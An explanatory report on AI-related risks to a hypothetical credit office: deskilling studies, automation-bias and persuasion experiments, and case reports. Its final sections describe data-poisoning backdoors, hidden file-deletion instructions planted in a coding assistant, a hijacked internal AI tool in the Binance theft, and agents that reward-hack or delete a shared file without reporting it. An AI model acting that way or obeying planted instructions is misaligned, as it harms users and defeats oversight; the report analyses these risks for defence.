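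*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those the same 19 doctors had done in the three months before the AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a plausible range for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

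But the patients also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine people on their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference. However, the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of the patients, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

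The results from the days with AI also suggest that the patients were different. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, AI raises the detection rate by about 8 percentage points, which would more than offset a 6-point loss of skill. Either the doctors had come to rely on AI so heavily that they did worse with it than they had done alone, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The second explanation probably accounts for at least part of the fall.

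Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors who worked without it may already have lost some skill by using it on other days. That could be true, but Zhou points out that we would have to check each trial's design to know.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, thinks overwork might be to blame, since the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. But these figures leave out screening examinations, which had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. More convincingly, he questions whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may just have changed their habits. A doctor who is used to seeing markers on the screen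 might search less actively, and an eye-tracking experiment that Zhou cites found that people moved their eyes less when they had AI. Such a habit is closer to withheld effort than to lost skill, and might disappear soon after the AI is removed.

### Doctors in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, and finally without it again. The Norwegian figures below count examinations in which the doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

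| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's unaided detection changed significantly. Pedersen and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from the Polish study, think the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any harm may therefore wear off once the AI is gone, in which case an outage would be worst in its first days.

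A Japanese study counts against this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Presumably the doctors moved between rooms, much as the Polish doctors alternated between days. The Japanese doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas got better. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations.

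These reassuring results have weaknesses too. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may have mostly ignored it, in which case they had little chance to become dependent on it. Their results are also compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, which overlaps with the Polish range. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months of practice between the first and last stages but, after adjustment for differences between patients, were no better at the end. AI may have slowed their learning, or they may already have learned most of what practice could teach them. In Japan, gains from three years of practice could also have hidden a loss of skill from using AI.

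*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. I don't expect this kind of AI to cause experienced doctors a large and lasting loss of skill, though a small or temporary loss is quite possible. The credit office worries me more, because these doctors still steered the camera and looked at the screen themselves, whereas an analyst who always has AI write her reports gets no practice.

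### Students on a mathematics platform

For students, the concern is that they never learn the skill. Rismanchian and colleagues studied this using ALEKS, an online mathematics program. They couldn't see who was using AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer within seconds. Graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot, because the student has to read a graph and manipulate it on the screen. Better teaching or faster software should affect both, so if students speed up only on word problems after ChatGPT's release, AI is the likely reason.

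Over the eleven quarters to September 2025, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, but did not detectably change among ten-year-olds, who presumably had less freedom to use chatbots.

The researchers then looked at a placement test that American colleges use to decide which mathematics courses a student can take. Some students take it under supervision and others alone. Those working alone sped up on word problems by 11.6%, while supervised students did not speed up. If students had become quicker at mathematics, they would have been quicker under supervision too.

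To measure knowledge, the researchers used questions that the program had assigned at random:

| Test conditions | Change in the odds of solving a word problem, relative to graph problems | What this would mean for a student who used to have a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Down 25% | About 53% |
| Unsupervised | Up 85% | About 74% |

The supervised result is the important one, but it is fairly imprecise. It comes from 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could plausibly be between 2% and 44%.

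Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could plausibly explain why the two results point in opposite directions. But the two could have separate causes. The unsupervised result is good evidence that students use AI during tests, but it doesn't prove that using AI while studying made them learn less. For example, students who reached college after 2022 had also missed school during the pandemic, which might have hurt their work on word problems more than on graphs. The study-time and test data also come from different groups of students, so the researchers couldn't follow anyone from copying answers to failing a test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

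AI is still the most likely cause, because Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect when they randomly assigned AI in Turkish schools. But this method will probably stop working as more students get AI that can read graphs and operate a web browser.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found signs of dependence by accident. It had found that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in early 2025, and in August it began a second experiment to see whether that had changed. In this experiment, 57 programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for.

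In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that the results were unreliable because many programmers would not accept these terms. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

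These programmers were unwilling to work without AI, but they may still have been able to. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, so this programmer evidently expected to be able to finish them without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which is unpleasant but possible. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, though METR thinks programmers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

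Someone who really needs ten times as long without AI depends on it, but may not have lost any skill. The same task might have taken them 20 hours before AI existed. To test for skill loss, researchers would have to compare programmers' unaided work now with their unaided work on similar tasks a few years ago. METR's main estimates instead compare work with and without AI during the same period. For the ten programmers who had also been in the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. Better AI could explain the change from the first study's slowdown to a speed-up, but so could programmers getting slower without AI.

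The analysts' unwillingness to work unaided still matters, because the credit office could keep them in practice only by requiring them to do it or paying them extra.

### What surveys and expert opinion are worth

Workers' own accounts aren't enough to establish whether AI use has changed their skills. Most of the frequent users in the Gallup survey that Kemp reported had noticed no change in mental effort. But people can miss a change in their own abilities, as when the Turkish students didn't realise they had learned less with AI. People may also hide how much they use AI. Rismanchian and colleagues cite a study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of using AI denied it. Errors can also go the other way, and METR warns that programmers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable.

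People who dislike thinking through problems may be more likely to use AI, which also makes it hard to tell from surveys whether heavy use weakens critical thinking. A worker who reports thinking less may only be spending less effort on routine drafting. Surveys are more useful when they ask about things people can easily observe, such as when they last did a task without AI or whether a colleague could take it over.

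Experts disagree about how much overreliance matters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 20th for severity but 8th when the experts named the three risks that concerned them most.

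Part of the gap may arise because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, while everyone could name their top concerns. The severity scale also suits sudden disasters better than a slow loss of skill. It covers deaths, financial losses, damage to democracy and several other harms, but has no category for people becoming less capable. Small differences in ratings can also change the rankings a lot, because the top five risks were only 0.05 points apart on a five-point scale.

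Even assuming sensible precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including those they ranked low, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that their experts may be unusually worried about AI and are not trained forecasters. The experts answered in late 2025, before the Norwegian study and METR's report came out. Their opinions are useful for deciding what to investigate but add little to the evidence on whether people are losing skills.

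### Does a lost skill matter if the tool keeps working?

Few office workers can still take shorthand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. If AI does a task better than people can, losing the old skill may be acceptable.

This argument can be strong, as it is for colonoscopy. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Suppose that regular AI use reduced doctors' unaided rate by 6 points, as in Poland, to 30.7%. Compared with never using AI, a hospital's detection rate would be 8 points higher when the AI was working and 6 points lower when it wasn't. Patients would be worse off overall only if the AI was unavailable more than 57% of the time. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, told the Science Media Centre that doctors should keep their diagnostic skills in case a cyberattack takes the AI away. By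 this calculation, a week-long attack would undo only a small part of a year's gains, though doctors would be more likely to miss adenomas in patients examined that week.

The calculation depends on AI helping as much in ordinary hospitals as it did in the trials. Experienced doctors in Norway gained nothing from it, and when Zhou's hospital tried a system, the detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without. Where AI brings no benefit, even a small loss of skill means that using it does more harm than good.

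People may also gain new skills as they lose old ones. Some of METR's programmers ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent finished its task. They were becoming more like managers, and a good manager doesn't need to be able to do every job as fast as the staff. But managers do need to recognise bad work, and doctors who had stopped looking for growths themselves might not notice if the AI began to miss one type.

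## Controlled experiments: whether people notice wrong or slanted advice

If the credit office's AI keeps working but starts to give bad advice, the office is safe only if the analysts notice. In experiments, people caught some wrong advice but followed enough of it to do noticeably worse. Slanted advice moved people's opinions even when they recognised the slant. Expertise and rewards for accuracy helped somewhat. General warnings about bias did not help, but in one trial a warning attached to each answer did.

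### Wrong answers to puzzles

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people on short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

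In the first of three experiments, people consulted the assistant on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The table shows how often people solved the puzzles, including those who had an assistant and ignored it.

| Experiment | No AI | AI gives right answers | AI gives wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no rewards | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
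| Third, no rewards | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. In the first experiment, wrong answers from the AI lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on average. People looked at those answers only 53% of the time, so if the assistant made no difference on the other questions, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions where they looked. People with the assistant were also more confident than those without it (77% against 65%), and confidence was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers.

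In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they asked the AI for an answer and it was wrong, they rejected it 42% of the time, compared with 20% among people without rewards or feedback. But they were much better at solving the puzzles alone, so wrong advice still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 12 for the others. The size of these drops is uncertain because each person answered only one question without AI. It would be hard to give most workers such quick feedback. A credit analyst, for example, may wait years to find out whether a company repays its loan.

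Time pressure made people who used the assistant regularly less likely to solve the puzzles on which it was wrong. They solved 12% of these with 30 seconds per question, compared with 20% with no time limit. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

It was reasonable to trust the assistant, since ordinary chatbots can usually solve such puzzles. In that respect the experiment resembles a case where a system with a good record is compromised and starts to fail. But the assistant was wrong half the time, and someone tampering with a real system would probably make it fail much less often, giving users fewer chances to become suspicious.

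### Wrong advice to doctors

Doctors might be harder to mislead, because they know their subject and have learned to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional medical sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

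Doctors who received only sound recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who received faulty recommendations in three of their six cases. If both groups did equally well when the advice was sound, the second group was right only about 62% of the time when it was faulty. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

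Experience seems to offer partial protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

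In both experiments, the researchers planted the errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that an AI system made by itself. In that study, 46 doctors, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, answered questions alone and then saw the system's answers, with the sources it cited. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, and the doctors kept their own answer in only 31 of them.

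The citations seem to have made a large difference. Doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support in the sources. Still, anyone who tampers with a system has a good reason to make it cite real documents. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that an AI system had invented. Looking up the cases would have exposed those errors, but it takes more work to see that a real source doesn't support the claim it's cited for.

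*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the most reassuring result, from a randomised trial of an AI system for examining lung tissue. The system showed pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. By the paper's strict definition, adopting the AI's error harmed the pathologist's diagnosis in only 12 observations. The pathologists could examine the tissue themselves, and the AI was rarely wrong. An analyst who reads the company's accounts herself might do as well.

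#### A warning that helped

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors worked through six cases using a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted errors in three of its recommendations. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and each recommendation came with a traffic-light colour and a rating from three AI models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

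This warning showed doctors which answers to doubt, so they did not have to doubt them all. It would work against tampering with ChatGPT alone, but it would fail if the three other models had the same fault. It also makes doctors depend on more AI.

### What happens when one answer in twenty is wrong?

Suppose the credit office writes 1,000 reports, and the AI's advice is right for 95% of them. The analysts catch a fifth of its errors, as people without rewards did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The AI is wrong about 50 companies, the analysts catch 10 of these errors, and 40 wrong reports go out:

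5% × (1 − 0.2) = 4%

If the analysts would make mistakes in 10% of reports on their own, they are better off using the AI. If they caught 42% of its errors, as people with rewards and feedback did, 2.9% of reports would be wrong.

But this assumes that the analysts never reject good advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people rejected 7.3% of the right answers they had asked for. If the analysts rejected good advice at the same rate and were wrong each time they did, they would add 69 wrong reports, and nearly 11% of the total would be wrong. Making people more suspicious can therefore backfire unless it also makes them better at telling good advice from bad.

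Now suppose someone has tampered with the AI and chooses which 50 companies it is wrong about. At worst, the analysts catch none of the errors, and the share of wrong reports rises from 4% to 5%. The damage can grow far more than that, because the adversary can choose the reports that matter most. Suppose the 50 largest loans make up 40% of the money the bank lends, and the largest alone makes up 2%.

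| Which advice is wrong | Wrong reports | Share of lending based on a wrong report |
|---|---|---|
| A random 5%; analysts catch a fifth | 4% | About 4% |
| The 50 largest loans; analysts catch a fifth | 4% | About 32% |
| The 50 largest loans; analysts catch nothing | 5% | 40% |
| Only the largest loan; analysts don't catch it | 0.1% | 2% |

The last row is probably the most realistic attack, because a company that wants a loan gains nothing from errors about other companies. The AI would be right 99.9% of the time, more often than the honest system in the first row. A manager who rechecked 20 reports at random would have a 98% chance of missing the false one. She would do better to recheck the largest loans, or those where a wrong answer would benefit someone.

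Ordinary errors aren't truly random, because they tend to fall on difficult cases, where analysts are also more likely to miss them. But they aren't concentrated where a borrower would profit most. An AI system's average accuracy can therefore be a good reason to rely on it when the only concern is ordinary errors, but it is a poor guide to how much damage an adversary could do with the system.

### Slanted advice

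A slanted answer can be harder to notice than a wrong one, because every statement in it may be true. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on this. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a language-model writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

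*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* confirmed this in two experiments with 2,582 people. As participants wrote about social issues, the assistant suggested ways to complete their sentences, and their opinions moved towards its position. The suggestions influenced people more than reading the same content as ordinary text did, so part of the effect seems to come from working the ideas into one's own writing. Most participants did not realise that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The researchers told some people about the bias beforehand and others afterwards. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, who worked on this study and the 2023 one, told Scientific American.

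Political slant has a similar effect in conversation. Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of an OpenAI model, without telling them which (*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, 2024). In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four public services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it.

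Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. In a second task, about little-known topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, people's opinions also tended to move in the direction of the model's slant. But the liberal model did not raise support for liberal policies more than the neutral model did, and the neutral model had also moved people in a liberal direction. Even researchers trying to build an unslanted model may find it hard.

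Just over half of the people who had a slanted model (54%) recognised that it was biased, but recognising the bias did not detectably protect them. This evidence is limited because the groups were small and people may have been more likely to notice the bias when the model pushed them harder. People who said they knew more about AI than most were slightly less affected in a few comparisons. Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend AI education, but the Pakistani doctors' 20-hour course did not stop wrong advice from misleading them.

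The slanted models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. For example, the conservative model's responses focused more on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices. An analyst might check every sentence, find nothing false and still come away with a distorted picture.

### When people know the AI is trying to persuade them

Three large studies tested AI models instructed to persuade people. Some participants knew this in advance, which gave them a better chance to resist than users of a secretly slanted assistant would have.

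In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people's agreement with a statement by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. When the researchers surveyed some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

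Even a small model can be made persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a system to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose among replies from a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop. The model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, far more than most people could look up as they talked.

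Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations about candidates in the 2024 American presidential election. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that more than 2,300 people rated Donald Trump and Kamala Harris out of 100, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported one of them. Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. The effects were weaker a month later but persisted. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

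Newer models can be more persuasive than experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved people's views by 4.6 points more than a group of elite debaters that included four world champions. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, so its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply.

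Participants in such experiments may report a change of mind because they think the researchers want one. That is less likely to explain another result from the same study, in which AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

### From one conversation to a whole population

These results do not mean that a slanted AI system could move a whole country's opinion by 10 points, because the researchers paid people to focus on a political conversation that many users would never start. If one adult in ten had such a conversation, it moved them by 10 points, and 40% of the effect lasted a month, the population's average opinion would differ by 0.4 points after that month.

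Repeated use could produce a larger effect. If people had the same conversation every month, and 40% of the remaining effect survived each further month, the shift in their opinions, measured just before each new conversation, would level off at about 6.7 points (4 + 1.6 + 0.64 and so on). The shift could be smaller if people grew tired of the argument, or larger if the part that survives the first month lasted much longer. None of these studies followed people who used a slanted assistant every day for months. The closest evidence is *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, in which people judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy. When a biased AI system disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and working with it made their own judgments more biased.

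People also get information from newspapers, friends and rival AI systems, which may cancel out much of the slant in one AI's advice. This is a good objection to predictions of mass manipulation, particularly in national elections, where both sides campaign hard and most voters already know the candidates. In most of the experiments, people had only the AI to talk to. But people don't always use the other sources available to them. The Pakistani doctors could consult conventional medical sources, and wrong advice still did serious damage. Someone who doesn't notice a slant has no particular reason to look for a second opinion.

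Slanted news media can also influence people who have plenty of alternatives. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Those viewers chose Fox and could easily learn where it stood, while a secretly slanted assistant could reach people who thought it was neutral. Even a shift of one or two points in the same direction can decide a close election.

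Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, points out that persuasion serves democracy only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. People can usually do this when judging a presidential candidate, but it is much harder when judging an obscure law or a mid-sized company whose accounts only one analyst will read.

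## Case reports: tampered and misaligned systems

Documented cases show that outsiders can tamper with AI tools, and that AI agents sometimes cheat or break rules without any tampering. The cases contain little evidence that people were harmed by believing a tampered system's advice. The most expensive one, the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, was mostly an ordinary break-in. But the record probably understates the harm from tampered advice, because a slanted credit report is harder to notice than stolen money.

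### Where someone could tamper

Many people influence the credit office's AI before an analyst asks it anything. A developer trains the model on text from many sources. The developer or the office gives it standing instructions, such as to flag any company with rising debts. The model reads whatever documents the analysts upload, and it may be able to use tools such as the office's email or database.

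| Point of tampering | Who could do it | Whom one success reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes text that the developer collects; a data seller; an insider | Potentially every user of the model |
| Standing instructions | An insider, or an intruder who can change the settings | Every user of that product, or one office if the instructions are its own |
| Material the system reads | Anyone who can send a document or publish a web page | People who ask about that document or subject |
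| Connected tools | An intruder on a staff member's computer; the maker of the tool | One organisation and its customers |
| Suppliers of software, model files or computers | An insider at the supplier, or an intruder there | Every customer of that supplier |

The easiest attacks tend to reach the fewest people. A company that hides text in its own accounts affects only the lenders who read them. Tampering with the training data could affect everyone who uses the model, but the attacker has to get text into the data and can't be sure what the model will learn. A system's owner can also change most of what an attacker might tamper with, but that is a matter of control rather than tampering.

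An attack that reaches many offices is also more likely to be discovered. Suppose each office with a tampered system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing in any month. If ten offices use it, the chance that any of them notices within a year is about 11%. If 10,000 use it, somebody will almost certainly notice in the first month and can warn the others. An attacker can avoid this by making the system misbehave only in rare circumstances, such as when a report mentions a particular company.

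### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular word or other signal. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that in small models, poisoned training examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once clean, contrasting examples are added. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer in German. A second model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned the name Michael and to no other prompts.

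A developer who tests each batch of data separately could therefore miss the danger. But the risk to large commercial models remains uncertain, because Clarke and colleagues only gave two small models some extra training on data they had constructed themselves. The effect could be weaker or stronger in larger models or during the main stage of training, neither of which they tested. They also cite research by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, regardless of how much clean data the models were trained on. The largest of those models had 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), so it was also small compared with the leading commercial models.

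### Propaganda written for chatbots

It takes less skill to publish propaganda on the open web and hope that chatbots repeat it. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although its sites have few human readers.

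Researchers disagree about how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and sells data on false claims to AI companies, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It reported in March 2025 that 33% of the answers repeated the claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. It also found that 8% of answers referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, and most of those described the source as unverified or disputed.

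The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard included leading questions and requests to write articles promoting the false claims, so its figure covers users who wanted propaganda as well as those who didn't. Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots mostly use these sites when reputable ones have published little on a subject. If so, the propaganda will rarely affect answers about well-covered news, however many articles the network publishes.

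That is less reassuring for the credit office, since hardly anyone writes about most mid-sized companies. A company could fill the gap with flattering articles about itself. If the chatbot found them by searching the web, its provider could block the sites quickly, but claims a model learned in training are harder to remove. Both studies used questions the researchers chose and chatbots now well over a year old, so neither shows how often ordinary users encounter propaganda today or whether they believe it.

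### An update with orders to delete files

In July 2025, a hacker added hidden instructions to an official release of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, to make it delete the user's files and cloud resources. People had installed the extension nearly a million times, but Amazon said that an error in the added code had stopped it from running and that no customers lost anything. The hacker told 404 Media, the technology site that broke the story, that the error was deliberate and that the attack was a warning about Amazon's security.

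Programmers who installed this release were following the usual advice to keep software up to date. If the instructions had worked, one lapse at a supplier could have destroyed files at many companies within days. Recent backups would have helped those companies much more than a second AI assistant.

### The Binance theft

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the account Binance published on 3 November 2026. The attack began in June, when an engineer who worked on the exchange's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and sent him a coding test that contained malicious software.

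On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start emptying the wallets. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denies this.

Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding", or having AI write software from a description in ordinary language. The first engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement while trying to install an AI coding tool. But he downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, which programmers use to install all kinds of software, so he could have made the same mistake without any interest in AI.

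In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives a more convincing account of AI's part in the theft. In his view, the attack was new because the victim had AI tools that the attackers could use. The other steps, such as the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reuse of credentials, needed no AI model. The case is therefore a poor example of the "bloodbath of AI hacking" that an expert quoted in Sinkewicz (2026), *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, predicted the day after the theft.

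The AI tool seems to have mattered because of what it could access, not because anyone believed its answers. Anyone who takes over an agent can do whatever the agent has permission to do. If the credit office lets an agent read accounts but not send email or change records, an intruder who hijacks it gains much less.

Binance bore most of the loss. It promised to cover all customer losses, and EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the exchange had replenished 98% of the affected token assets within two days.

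### Systems that cheat without tampering

In reward hacking, a common form of misalignment, an agent cheats to pass a check instead of doing the task properly. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

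| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating rates vary so widely that the choice of model matters a great deal. The company's name is a poor guide, because Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and the model that cheated most. A buyer should look at results for the exact model, and check again whenever the provider replaces it. Small differences between models mean little, since the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%.

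If the credit office gave an agent 1,000 tasks and Gray Swan's rates held, Grok 4.7 would cheat on 509 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 8. A manager who could recognise cheating and rechecked 20 tasks at random would almost certainly catch Grok, but would have only about a 15% chance of catching Astra. Astra would do far less damage, but the office could easily conclude that it never cheats and stop checking.

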